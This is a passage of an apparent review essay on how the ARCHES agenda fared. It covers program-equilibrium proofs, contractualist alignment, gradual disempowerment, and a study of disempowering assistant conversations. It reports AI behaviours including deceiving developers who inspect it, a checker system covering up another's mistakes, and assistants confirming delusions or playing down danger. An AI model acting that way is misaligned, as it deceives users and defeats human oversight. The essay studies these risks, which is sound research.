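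1. Write a sentence, Ψ, that reads: "If the programs can verify this sentence, they will cooperate."
2. Suppose the programs can verify Ψ. They can then also verify that they have done so, and the two facts together prove that they will cooperate.
3. A DUPOC that finds such a proof cooperates. So if the programs can verify Ψ, they will cooperate. That is exactly what Ψ states, so Ψ is true.
4. These steps are themselves a proof of Ψ, which the programs can find. They can therefore verify Ψ, and they cooperate.

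The argument follows the proof of Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955:

$$\text{if } \vdash (\Box p \rightarrow p), \text{ then } \vdash p$$

Here $\vdash$ means that a system of logic can prove what follows, and $\Box p$ means that a proof of $p$ exists. If the system can prove that $p$ is true if a proof of $p$ exists, then it can prove $p$ outright. In 2019, Critch extended the theorem to proofs of limited length, and ARCHES cites that result.

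DUPOC never cooperates with a program that defects against it, because a sound system of logic can't prove something false. A player who faces a DUPOC can therefore never score more than 2, and two DUPOCs are in program equilibrium even if their code differs.

A more trusting design, CUPOD ("cooperate unless proof of defection"), cooperates by default but does worse. Two CUPODs defect against each other, because the same argument now proves that they will. Critch and colleagues conjectured, but couldn't prove, that a DUPOC would defect against a CUPOD that cooperated with it.

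Duclaux and colleagues settled the question for a proof system in which the two moves are symmetrical. In such a system, swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length. The swap also turns a DUPOC into a CUPOD, so the two programs must make opposite moves. Since nobody can exploit a DUPOC, it must be the defector, and it scores 3 while the CUPOD loses 1. The proof checker Lean has verified the result as part of about 159,000 lines of code, mostly written by AI agents.

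### Putting a person into the game

Critch and Krueger define a human-compatible equilibrium as a human $H$, a program $P$ and an AI system $Q$ such that $P$ and $Q$ are in program equilibrium and $P$ playing against $Q$ is an excellent predictor of $H$ playing against $Q$. The definition uses $P$ because a person has no source code to reason about. If $P$ models $H$'s decisions well enough, what is true of $P$ should be roughly true of $H$.

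ARCHES gives three reasons why a game might have no equilibrium that keeps a place for humans. A person may be too slow, she may make worse decisions than software, or the other side may trust her less because she can't show it what is in her mind, whereas a computer can produce a complete record of its internal processes.

The payoffs from playing against a DUPOC show how much a player can lose by not being transparent. Suppose Alice plays against one herself. It can't prove that she will cooperate, so it defects, and she scores −1 if she cooperates and 0 if she defects. If she sends a DUPOC in her place, the two programs cooperate and hers scores 2. Alice gains at least 2 points by replacing herself, even if she is completely honest. Critch and colleagues consider it an advantage that DUPOCs reward only cooperation they can verify, and give nothing to opponents whose code is too tangled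 to analyse. A human brain can't meet that standard.

*Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction to the field for mathematicians, likewise observes that programs can be transparent to one another in a way that humans cannot. Duclaux and colleagues prove a related theorem about players who can switch to any move without changing what their opponent sees. If both players can do this, the only stable outcomes in pure strategies are those of the ordinary game, so in the Prisoner's Dilemma both defect. One such player is enough to make mutual cooperation unstable, because she can defect unseen and get a payoff of 3 instead of 2.

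Critch and colleagues also analyse a version of DUPOC that acts partly at random, as any realistic model of a person would. If each program aims to cooperate 90% of the time, both cooperate at least 80% of the time. Outside a single game between strangers, people can also earn trust without revealing their thoughts. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* describes how institutions support cooperation by making a game repeat, linking it to other games, or making promises binding. A contract might therefore persuade Alice's partners to trust her, but it wouldn't make her write faster or better.

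The definition ensures that no program would score noticeably better than Alice in the game, but a program that does her job about as well could still replace her. If $P$ predicts Alice well, then $P$ is such a program, and her employer could save her salary by running it instead. Alice is protected only if the other side has some reason to treat her differently from a good imitation.

In Critch and Krueger's simplest example, the other player asks, "Are you human?" and pays a reward only if the answer is yes. They wonder whether people are irreplaceable only in games of this sort. They also raise the possibility that AI systems could defer to humans in a way that lasts as the systems evolve and copy themselves. The systems' behavior would then keep a place for people, whether or not people were the cheapest option.

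### Direction 12: generative models of open-source equilibria

Direction 12 covers the theory of players who can see inside each other, now called *open-source game theory*. Critch and Krueger suggested starting with one person and one fairly transparent AI system. In their analogy, Alice reads Bob's body language so well that he can't begin to plan a deception without her noticing. They wanted to know whether a powerful system could learn to deceive developers who can inspect it, and whether its existence might tempt the developers to use it in ways that harm the public.

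ARCHES also warned that developers might use the theory to help machines coordinate with each other before anyone had worked out how to include people. Later research has concentrated on machines.

Critch and colleagues came closest to including people in 2022, when they applied DUPOC to human institutions. Two institutions would inspect each other's policies, culture and staff, then sign a "cooperative affidavit" predicting that they will cooperate. The prediction is circular, but if each institution has a firm policy of cooperating once it knows the other will, reading the document is enough to make it come true without enforcement. Critch and colleagues did not test the idea on real institutions, and it would give individual workers little protection, because a company could be transparent and cooperative and still replace all its staff.

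Language models have since made experiments possible. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested whether models could understand strategies written as code. They took 239 programs written by people for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked models which ones would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini did best. It was right 88% of the time when the programs' titles were hidden and 84% when every name in the code was scrambled.

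They then had agents running on the Kimi K2 model write programs to play against each other, and let the agents see their opponent's last program before writing the next. Some agents were told to maximise their score, some to maximise it without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. The researchers used the scores to simulate which types would spread through a population. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, either the honest or the deceptive agents could take over, depending on the starting mix. In a game about collecting coins, the agents told only to maximise their score always won. People had written the strategies in the first test, but no person played in the games.

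*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a contest that a person could enter more easily, because players write their strategies in ordinary language. One player, the dictator, either shares a sum of money equally or takes all of it. Claude Opus 4.6 reads both players' strategies and decides what the dictator's strategy implies. The winning strategy, out of nine, was to share with anyone who would share in return. Always sharing came eighth and always taking came last. Two other models agreed with more than 96% of the 81 decisions.

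Glass points out that this format is accessible to human participants. But a person who writes down a strategy supplies only $P$. The language model carries out the document, and nobody checks whether the person would actually share when her document commits her to sharing. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) also uses language models to interpret strategies, as a practical form of program equilibrium.

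Duclaux and colleagues studied programs that know only part of what there is to know about each other. They found that cooperation generally rose as the programs learned more, except in narrow ranges where they knew very little. They see this rise as a danger because an AI system assigned to check another's work may cooperate with it by covering up mistakes. Designers may therefore want to limit what the systems can learn about each other. Such limits might also help people by reducing software's advantage in earning trust from other software.

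Their framework allows one player to see more than the other, so it could represent a person who can read an AI system's code while the system can't read her mind. But in the experiments, both players are programs that get the same kind of information.

Direction 12 is *taken up*, with partial fit. ARCHES influenced this work through Critch, since Duclaux and colleagues solved a problem from the 2022 paper, which builds on the mathematics that ARCHES cites. None of these experiments includes a human player, so the theory has developed mostly in the way Critch and Krueger warned about.

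### How norms differ from preferences

A *norm*, unlike a preference, is a shared rule about how people should behave, and it can rule out something that everyone directly involved would like. Critch and Krueger illustrate this with a date between Alice, who works for Alphacorp, and Bob, who works for Betacorp. Alice offers to have Alphacorp buy Betacorp's widgets at an exorbitant price. Betacorp's shareholders would gain, and Bob has never read the relevant law, but he may still refuse because he feels that Alice is betraying her employer. An AI system that had learned only Betacorp's preference for profit would accept the deal.

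Direction 27 (social contract learning) is about teaching AI systems to respect these unwritten terms. Critch and Krueger thought self-driving cars would be a good place to study them. A car that forces its way into a queue may please its passenger, but if every car does this, the road jams and all passengers get home later. Each car therefore has to serve its passenger while respecting an arrangement with everyone else on the road.

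Direction 19 (human-compatible ethics learning) attempts to derive norms from something more basic. Many people feel loyal to the parents, teachers and countries that made their lives possible. An AI system might similarly feel, or act as if it felt, loyalty to everyone who allowed it to exist, including the public. Critch and Krueger suggested letting systems discover cooperative principles from scratch and testing whether those were enough to sustain cooperation with people. They hoped one such principle might be to avoid acquiring too much power.

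### Alignment by agreement

The closest later work to Direction 27 is *contractualist* alignment, named after the philosophical tradition that bases moral rules on agreement. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) proposes aligning AI systems with standards that people could accept despite wanting different things. It argues that people will agree much more easily on norms than on a single ranking of every possible outcome. Where they have not agreed, a system could work out what they would have agreed to if they had bargained.

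Imagining a negotiation among everyone affected takes a lot of computation. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) therefore proposes that AI systems use approximations when time or computing power is short. An assistant might follow a familiar rule for a trivial request and think through everyone's objections before a serious decision.

The two papers differ on a point that matters for Direction 29. *Resource Rational Contractualism* assumes that agreements aim at mutual benefit. This works well while everyone has something to offer, but a worker whom machines can replace has little to bargain with, and the others might do just as well without her. *Beyond Preferences* also discusses a stricter standard, under which the rules must be justifiable to each person on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject. The worker could reasonably reject a rule that left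 her with nothing, even if she had nothing to offer in return. A social contract that keeps a place for humans probably needs the stricter standard.

There is little evidence yet on how well any of this works in AI systems. *Resource Rational Contractualism* cites research showing that people use a range of such approximations when their decisions affect others, but that research is about people, not AI systems. *Beyond Preferences* points to methods that align language assistants with norms collected from the public, such as the chatbot rules in *Collective Constitutional AI*, but says these methods suit one type of AI system and still lack a general theory. Direction 27 is *absorbed*, with partial fit.

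Glass's tournament includes something like a test of Direction 19. One strategy was to share only with players whose copies would cooperate with each other, which resembles the moral question of what would happen if everybody did the same. The strategy tied for fifth out of nine.

The tournament also shows how norms can conflict. Two of the most successful strategies cooperated with cooperators and punished players who always took, but they treated players who shared with everyone differently. One strategy punished these unconditional sharers for supporting takers, and the other punished anyone who would exploit them, so the two strategies punished each other. Glass then simulated populations under strong selection, starting from random mixes. In about 80% of cases, the harsher norm prevailed and the unconditional sharers almost disappeared. In the other 20%, they survived under the protective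 norm.

Almost everyone who remained was sharing in both cases, so a measure of cooperation would barely distinguish the two outcomes. A stable, cooperative population can still have eliminated its most trusting members, and it could also eliminate its slowest. Direction 19 is *dormant* because the principles that succeed in these contests have not been tested with people, which is the second half of the plan.

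### An experiment on Direction 29

The mathematics of Direction 29 also remains *dormant*, although the worry about economic displacement behind it returned in 2025. None of the work on open-source games puts a person in Alice's position and measures the incentive to replace her. Researchers could now do this with existing tools:

1. Choose a job that a person does with an AI system, such as negotiating purchases, and pay the employer according to the results.
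2. Record many people doing the job and train a model to predict their choices, as researchers did with Centaur. Check the predictions on new people. This model is $P$.
3. Let the employer replace the person with $P$ or with the best available AI agent, at realistic prices.
4. Measure how much the employer would gain from each replacement.
5. Repeat the experiment with more time for each decision, with better advice for the person, or with a way for her to make binding promises.

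The last step would show which of the three obstacles matters most. Suppose an employer earns £40 an hour after costs with a person in the job and £46 with the best AI agent. If binding promises raise the £40 to £45, most of the problem was trust, and a change in contract law might help. If only extra time raises it, the person was too slow, and faster AI systems will probably make her position worse.

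The researchers would need to repeat the experiment whenever much better models came out, because newer agents may be able to take jobs that are safe today. They should also run it with and without a rule that rewards the other side for dealing with a human. If people keep their place only when that rule applies, the answer to Critch and Krueger's question would be discouraging, but legislators would learn which jobs depend on legal protection.

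## What the gradual-disempowerment literature revived

Critch and Krueger also worried about what would happen if nearly every employer replaced a negotiator with software, though a single replacement would change little outside that employer's office. They listed the result among the social conditions that make a catastrophe more likely. Two of those conditions are close to the subject of the gradual-disempowerment literature, which began in 2025.

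### Displacement and enfeeblement in ARCHES

Under economic displacement (Type 2b), most people have no power to bargain for humanity's survival because machines have replaced them in the economy. Critch and Krueger suggest that idealists might set up autonomous companies to make an industry such as finance or manufacturing more efficient or transparent. Other autonomous companies might then take up mining, oil drilling and forestry to supply the first ones with raw materials. Strikes and boycotts work today because companies need workers and customers. If autonomous companies could sustain and expand an economy without human workers or customers, people would have no bargaining power left.

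That economy as a whole could be prepotent even if no single company was. Its pollution and resource use would then endanger people by default, unless the leading companies agreed to protect them for some reason other than their economic output. Nobody would be responsible for deploying the whole economy, so perhaps nobody would make it safe. Critch and Krueger wanted ways to coordinate that would keep people, and AI systems aligned with them, economically relevant.

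Human enfeeblement (Type 2c) means that people grow physically or mentally weaker because AI systems help them or interfere with them. For example, a generation that had always left its nuclear reactors to software might lack the judgement to manage them. Critch and Krueger proposed tracking physical health, attention span, numeracy, literacy, working memory and social skills so that people would notice a widespread decline. They pointed out that similar research on the internet was mostly observational, which made it hard to draw clear policies from it.

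### The production web

ARCHES describes where displacement could end but says little about why sensible people would let it happen. Critch addressed this in a 2021 essay, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, which tells several versions of one story. In the first, companies buy software to advise their managers, and it ends up doing most of the managers' work. Companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies, in industries such as materials, construction and utilities, begin to trade with each other and form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside.

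The companies' workers retire on generous terms, and everyone enjoys cheap goods. The low prices also make it hard to show in court that the companies are causing harm. By the time people realise that the companies' goals are incompatible with human survival, they depend on the companies too much to stop them. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen gradually run out.

Critch then varies the details. In the second version, software replaces engineers before managers. In the third, banks automate to keep up and governments demand detailed reports, but some countries loosen their rules to attract the companies, and stricter countries have to follow or fall behind. Every version ends the same way. Critch calls this a *robust agent-agnostic process*, one that tends towards the same result whoever carries out each step. A group of friends walking to a restaurant is a harmless example. It doesn't matter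 much who walks in front, and if one wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up.

If competition drives the process, aligning or shutting down one company will not stop it, because another will do the same. Critch therefore recommended both reducing competitive pressure and giving AI systems strong preferences against pushing people aside. He left the question of how much pressure is tolerable for later work.

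The 2023 taxonomy by Critch and Stuart Russell made the production web a category of risk. *Gradual Disempowerment* quotes their explanation that once the web is closed, the companies don't need people as workers or customers and so have no economic reason to protect them. It also quotes a 2024 post in which Critch gives a 50% chance that humanity will gradually cede control to AI in a way that leads to extinction. He thought this would most likely happen in the 2030s, with the last people dying in the 2040s. These figures are his personal judgement.

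### The argument of *Gradual Disempowerment*

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four colleagues published *Gradual Disempowerment* in January 2025. They argue that people could permanently lose their influence even if AI improves only in small steps and no AI system tries to seize power. The argument has six premises:

1. Economies, cultures and states currently give people a fair amount of what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
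2. They do so partly because people steer them deliberately, for instance by voting, and partly because they can't function without human work and thought.
3. If AI replaces that work and thought, both of these influences weaken.
4. These systems already reward some outcomes that are bad for people, and AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one can make the others worse.
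6. If they all drift away from what people want, people will end up unable to command resources or influence events, and perhaps unable to keep themselves alive.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to see how much society's dependence on people protects them, because that dependence has always existed.

Companies make what people want largely because people have wages to spend. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of GDP for over a century. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to do more complex ones, but AI could take over those as well. Employers also pay for safety standards and social insurance when they hire people, and they have few equivalent costs when they use AI. Once people expect AI to take over an occupation, they have less reason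 to train for it, which makes replacement more likely.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Disempowerment is relative if, for example, the economy grows twentyfold while people's total income only doubles. If prices stay the same, people can buy twice as much, but their share of all income has fallen from 100% to 10%, so the economy mostly serves other purposes. Disempowerment becomes absolute if AI-run businesses bid up the price of land and energy until people can't afford food. Rising wages would not be a reliable sign of safety, because in a simplified model in the paper, wages rise and then collapse before automation is complete.

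In culture, ideas have always needed living people to pass them on, so an ideology that destroyed its followers would tend to die out with them. That limit disappears if AI systems can create ideas and pass them to each other. The paper's early example is "Sydney", an emotionally volatile character in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became part of the training data for later models, and a few lines of prompting can now produce a similar character in models from other companies. Sydney did little damage, but it shows how a cultural pattern can spread because machines reproduce it easily.

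States need citizens to pay taxes, serve in the army and staff government offices. Governments that get their money elsewhere, such as from oil, tend to be less responsive to their citizens, which is the closest thing the gradual-disempowerment argument has to a historical test. AI could free a government from needing taxpayers, as well as soldiers and police officers who might refuse an order. Elections could continue while politicians relied on AI systems to work out what laws to pass and what existing laws said.

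People usually hope that one of these systems will correct another. If machines take everyone's job, the state can tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. But citizens would then depend on the state for money at the same time as the state stopped depending on them. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden. Companies could also spend their profits on influencing politics and culture, as the tobacco industry did for decades. Kulveit and colleagues offer some partial remedies, but they write in their summary that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

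### Did the paper revive ARCHES?

Krueger co-wrote both ARCHES and "Gradual Disempowerment", but the other five authors of the later paper did not help write ARCHES. "Gradual Disempowerment" cites ARCHES only in general terms, so the idea seems to have reached it mostly through the 2023 taxonomy and Critch's 2024 post.

The word "revived" is only partly accurate. Critch wrote about displacement in 2021, 2023 and 2024, so the concern was never abandoned. But Critch and a few collaborators did most of this writing, and the subject had regular workshops and a growing number of papers by other people only after January 2025.

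The problems in ARCHES and *Gradual Disempowerment* partly overlap. Economic displacement matches closely, since both papers describe a self-sufficient machine economy that nobody planned. Enfeeblement matches less well. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, people lose influence because machines outperform them, which could happen even if human health and intelligence did not decline. ARCHES also judges every outcome by its bearing on extinction, whereas Kulveit and colleagues count a permanent loss of influence as a catastrophe even if everyone lives comfortably. This brings them closer to the avoidable path to extinction that ARCHES set aside.

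Few of the paper's proposals correspond to the four multi/multi directions:

| Direction | Nearest proposal from 2025 | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| 26. Capacity oversight criteria | Find the tipping points beyond which people have too little influence | The limits apply to a whole society, not to a developer's resources |
| 27. Social contract learning | Promote cultural norms that support human influence | People would hold the norms, whereas ARCHES wanted AI systems to learn them |
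| 28. Reimplementation security | None | |
| 29. Human-compatible equilibria | Study "ecosystem alignment", or how to keep human values and agency in a society that includes AI | The aim is similar, but there is no mathematical model |

The other proposals, mainly for governments, include taxes on AI revenue, limits on what AI systems may own, faster democratic procedures, and regular measurement of AI's share of GDP. So the paper did much more to revive interest in the danger ARCHES described than in the research ARCHES recommended. This supports the split verdict on Direction 29.

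### Workshops, models and proposals

*Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025* (Schaeffer, 2025) lists four of the paper's authors as organisers of a workshop on 14 July 2025. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most of the mental work people do. *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes* reports that the first talk was about whether anyone with other values can compete with "locusts", which would use every resource to multiply as fast as possible. Direction 29 raises much the same question about people and machines.

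A second workshop followed in San Diego on 3 December 2025. The draft programme in *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Economics, Culture, and Governance* included talks on the economics of advanced AI and what a universal basic income would involve. *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, the announcement for the third workshop, held in Berkeley in May 2026, covers how political systems can adapt when people are no longer necessary and what the equilibrium would look like. The organisers invited economists, political scientists and sociologists as well as machine learning researchers, a much wider group than ARCHES was written for.

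Economists have a simple way to express displacement as a number. *Techno-Feudalism and the Rise of AGI* (2025) defines a "power shift" as the share of all income that goes to AI labour and to capital that AI systems own:

$$S = \frac{w_{AGI}L_{AGI} + r_{K_{AGI}}K_{AGI}}{Y}$$

The first term in the numerator is income from AI labour, the second is income from AI-owned capital, and $Y$ is total income. Suppose total income is 100, with 20 from human wages, 40 from human-owned capital, 30 from AI labour and 10 from AI-owned capital. Then $S$ is 0.4. But if the 30 from AI labour goes to the people who own the AI systems, as it would today, the share that humans don't own is only 0.1. The measure is therefore useful only once people have settled who receives the money.

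*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports Barnett's estimates that wages have about a 33% chance of falling below subsistence level within 20 years and a 67% chance within a century. People could still live on investments or state payments, so these are not estimates of starvation. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) builds the paper's economic scenario into a flowchart that runs from capable AI through lost jobs to people who can't afford to survive. It concludes that much of the risk management would have to happen late in that sequence, by managing how AI enters society and making sure people's needs are met.

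Other papers examine how institutions push people aside. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), which cites the 2023 taxonomy, argues that when AI systems allocate resources to whatever attracts most attention, human deliberation looks slow and expensive, and institutions remove it to save money. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) applies the idea to armed forces and finds that it still needs a formal framework that defines it clearly. The paper suggests tracking military systems over time, because people may lose control in steps too small to notice.

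*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses a stricter definition, under which people are permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence over society's direction and have no realistic way of regaining it. A fully automated economy would not meet this definition if voters could still change how it was run.

### Disempowerment in real conversations

The largest measurement so far is of individuals rather than institutions. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week of December 2025. Two of the researchers, Douglas and David Duvenaud, had also co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*.

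They call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs are false, her value judgements are not really her own, or her actions don't fit her values. In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might tell her that the forest is only scrubland, talk her out of caring about it, or write a public comment for her that doesn't express what she thinks.

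It is seldom clear from a transcript what someone really values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Its ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, which is a fairly lenient test on a four-level scale.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the assistant confirmed delusions or made up information, occurred in 0.076% of conversations. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of these. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software, which made up around 40% of use. In some of the worst cases, the assistant wrote all of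 a user's romantic messages, including the emojis, and told the user when to send them.

The researchers also looked for signs that harm had occurred. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a distorted view of reality, sometimes acting on it, and in 0.018% they had apparently done something against their values. Some regretted sending messages the assistant had written. The true rates are probably higher, because people who regret taking advice may never return to say so.

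Users rated conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential more favorably than average. These conversations also became more common in user feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, although this may be because different people were sending feedback.

A loss of influence over society doesn't follow directly from these conversations. Sharma and colleagues suggest that workers will compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI alone. If those teams win while doing work that doesn't reflect their human members' values, the economy could drift away from those values even while people keep their jobs. The study doesn't test this, nor does it measure enfeeblement, because its definition of disempowerment excludes most loss of skill, such as forgetting how to navigate by the stars when one owns a satnav.

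*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) explains in theory how an adviser that can only talk could gain control. Its influence grows as the user stops questioning it. If a user follows 10% of its suggestions at first and 90% a year later, the same bad suggestion is nine times as likely to do harm. A safety check before release would miss this if it tested only whether any single answer could do much damage.

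### Would people resist?

Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that gradual scenarios leave out the social mechanisms by which people respond to technology. In his view, *Gradual Disempowerment* includes only feedback that makes matters worse and treats people as onlookers. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers did the same in the 1830s, and screenwriters recently went on strike over AI. The next workers to lose their jobs may be skilled professionals who are better able to organise.

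Jedlička also doubts that disempowerment would be global. The European Union has strong protections for workers, and China's Communist Party keeps tight control over the economy, so both might limit the damage in ways the United States would not. The expectation of powerful AI could cause upheaval before the technology arrives. Jedlička calls this a "social singularity".

Kulveit and colleagues discuss strikes, boycotts and protest, but argue that these lose their force as people become less necessary. A strike puts little pressure on an employer if AI can do the work, and AI surveillance could help a government stop a protest before it starts. A country that gives up some of the benefits of AI to protect its citizens may also lose ground to one that doesn't. Jedlička himself notes that the direct effects of the machine-breaking were often short-lived.

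This reply is strong for the end of the process but weaker for the beginning, when employers still need most of their workers. Resistance at that stage could change the laws governing how AI spreads. Jedlička is therefore right that more futures are possible than the paper describes, though some of them involve violent conflict.

The essay *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* questions the first premise instead. If today's institutions serve people less well than the paper assumes, a society that is already bad at telling what is true may not notice them getting worse. The paper claims only that existing institutions respond to people to some degree, not that they are just. But if the essay is right, the paper's remedies could rely less on those institutions.

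### Would aligned assistants warn us?

Another objection is that the problem disappears if each AI system does what its user wants. In an online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, a commenter doubted that the scenario was plausible if developers could align individual systems cheaply, and noted that others had said the same about Critch's 2021 essay. On this view, someone with a truthful, highly capable assistant could ask what was going to happen and, if the answer was a disaster, ask how to prevent it.

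*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that the few dozen people who lead the most powerful governments and AI companies can cooperate more easily because they deal with each other repeatedly, and that their assistants would warn them if competition was about to make them lose everything. The essay's guess is that, if alignment is solved, the disempowerment of all humans is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

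Critch had answered an earlier version of the objection in 2021. In his scenario, a company's board at first meets regularly with its automated chief executive to check that it is doing what the board wants. When rivals stop holding such meetings and move faster, the board tells its own system to stop too. The system is obeying the board, and could even warn it of the consequences. Every board might wish that all of them would slow down, but a warning alone doesn't get them to agree to it.

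People may also not want to hear the warning. In the discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, another commenter argued that an assistant that satisfies people's preferences won't make them wiser. Someone may want a good future but not want to think about it, and an assistant can follow the second wish. Users' approval of disempowering conversations in the study by Sharma and colleagues suggests this is a real possibility. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* describes a world in which most people choose assistants that play down the danger and ignore those who don't.

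The objection is therefore more convincing for a few powerful leaders than for the public. Its strength depends on how many parties have to agree and whether the leaders' assistants are truthful by then.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* adds that a gradual problem leaves time to respond, and that people will understand it better once it begins. This is a reasonable argument for working on sudden dangers first. But waiting is safe only if people notice the change while they can still reverse it. By the time the change is obvious, they might have lost the bargaining power to act.

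### Would ownership and votes be enough?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that even if nobody earns a wage, people will keep their capital by default, that AI can invest it for them, and that governments can heavily tax anything AI systems earn for themselves. People with money would then decide what culture AI systems produce. A small number of people would likely become extremely powerful, while the rest would lose influence.

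*How to Count AIs* (2026) relies on a similar protection. It proposes "A-corps", legal entities that people would own and AI agents would work through. The owner would have little reason to let an agent spend the A-corp's money on the agent's own goals. The paper's answer to other kinds of disempowerment is political, since people will still be able to vote and regulate AI.

Kulveit and colleagues cite a reply by Beren Millidge, who argues that capital does not preserve power when technology changes quickly. English landowners began the industrial revolution rich and still lost power to entrepreneurs, although this means that power passed to other people. In the discussion of *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, one commenter went further and asked why very powerful AI would keep a system of human property rights that it disliked. The commenter assumes that the AI is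 already able and willing to overthrow the system, which is a more familiar AI takeover scenario.

Answering a commenter in the online discussion, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* admitted having little idea what companies do with the money invested in them. The co-author also thinks that many chief executives don't understand most of what goes on in their own companies. The commenter replied that shareholders still receive most of the profits, and asked how they would ever lose their purchasing power. The co-author expects the rule against strong rights for AI systems to be the most important safeguard, and the first to start failing.

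An owner who lets AI manage everything may keep her income but give up the decisions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* does not define this as a permanent loss of influence as long as she and others can realistically take the decisions back. Votes likewise protect people if a new government can change how AI systems run the country, but not if it can only choose among policies that those systems write and nobody else understands.

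Nobody in this debate has yet described, step by step, how the last wealthy owners would lose control to AI systems that were aligned with them. Until someone does, concentration of power is the better-supported prediction. ARCHES would not count that as an existential catastrophe, because the owners would survive and could keep others alive. But most people would have lost their bargaining power, as in Type 2b, and their survival would depend on the owners' choices.

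## Whether the case for preparing for many humans and many AI systems held up

The hope that aligned assistants would warn their owners in time belongs to a wider dispute, about how much of the problem remains once an AI system reliably serves one person. Critch and Krueger thought a great deal would remain. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Once people can delegate well to one powerful AI system, more people will soon want a share in it and more such systems will appear. Critch and Krueger call this the *multiplicity thesis*.
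2. Research on one person and one system helps later research on many.
3. Releasing systems that each serve one person can still do harm when those systems meet.
4. Researchers should therefore study the technical problems of many people and many systems before the world needs the answers.

Alignment is still important. Critch and Krueger describe it as the first and simplest prerequisite for safely introducing highly intelligent AI into society.

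### Many people, many systems

Critch and Krueger gave four reasons to expect that powerful AI will involve many people and many systems. Outsiders will want to own or control a powerful system, and its creators may disagree about how to use it. The creators can also make money by selling copies, and other research groups will try to match the system's abilities.

Copying and imitation have happened. Companies sell AI agents to the public, and the best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* (2026) describes work with AI as changing from "a single-player to a multiplayer experience". Anthropic is promoting a product, but other evidence also suggests this change. In *Worse Together* (2026), Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen cite a projection that Anthropic's programming agent alone would write over 20% of the changes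 to public code on GitHub by the end of 2026, and note that several people's agents can now add food to the same DoorDash order.

Shared control of a single system has made much less progress, as the dormant verdict for Direction 25 suggests. Most people got access to their own agent instead of sharing control of one with others, so the world went almost straight from single/single to multi/multi delegation.

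Critch and Krueger expected a world of many humans and many AI systems to come after methods for delegating effectively to one powerful system, but it arrived while those methods were still unreliable. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 461*, reports that researchers from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team and the start-up Timaeus founded a non-profit called Sequent because "alignment is not on track". The early arrival makes preparing for multi/multi delegation more urgent, but much single/single work also remains.

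### Better research can lead to worse releases

Some research has carried over from simple categories to complex ones, as the second premise predicts. The Habermas Machine, for example, predicts how each member of a group will rank a statement, much as a reward model predicts a rater's choice.

Finished safety methods carry over less well from one system to many. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* warns that many current techniques for monitoring, evaluation and alignment will not simply extend to many agents. Shen, Zhu and colleagues' *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* likewise warns that agents trained to be aligned individually can still act in misaligned ways as a group. These warnings are compatible with the second premise, which requires only that research on one system makes research on many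 easier.

The third premise rests on the difference between research benefits and deployment benefits. Learning how to make one agent serve its user better may help researchers who study groups of people and AI systems. But if the developer immediately sells that agent to thousands of people, copies of it will interact in situations nobody designed them for. Critch and Krueger point out that society often learns from premature releases, but it can't learn from one that causes human extinction.

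Large numbers create difficulties even if the systems never affect each other. Critch (2020), in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, imagines AI systems carrying out some operation a million times. If the chance of disaster is the same each time and the operations are independent, being just 55% sure that all of them are safe requires each one to be safe with probability

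$$0.55^{1/1{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.9999994$$

A thousand successful trials could not establish anything close to that.

### One agent for everyone or one agent each

Paliskara and colleagues tested what happens when agents with different users do affect each other. They built 77 scenarios in which people wanted more of a shared resource than was available. In one version, a single agent, the *coordinator*, served everyone. In a second, each person had a separate agent, and the agents could message each other. In a third, the separate agents could not communicate directly. The researchers chose tasks easy enough for current models that differences between the versions would mostly reflect coordination.

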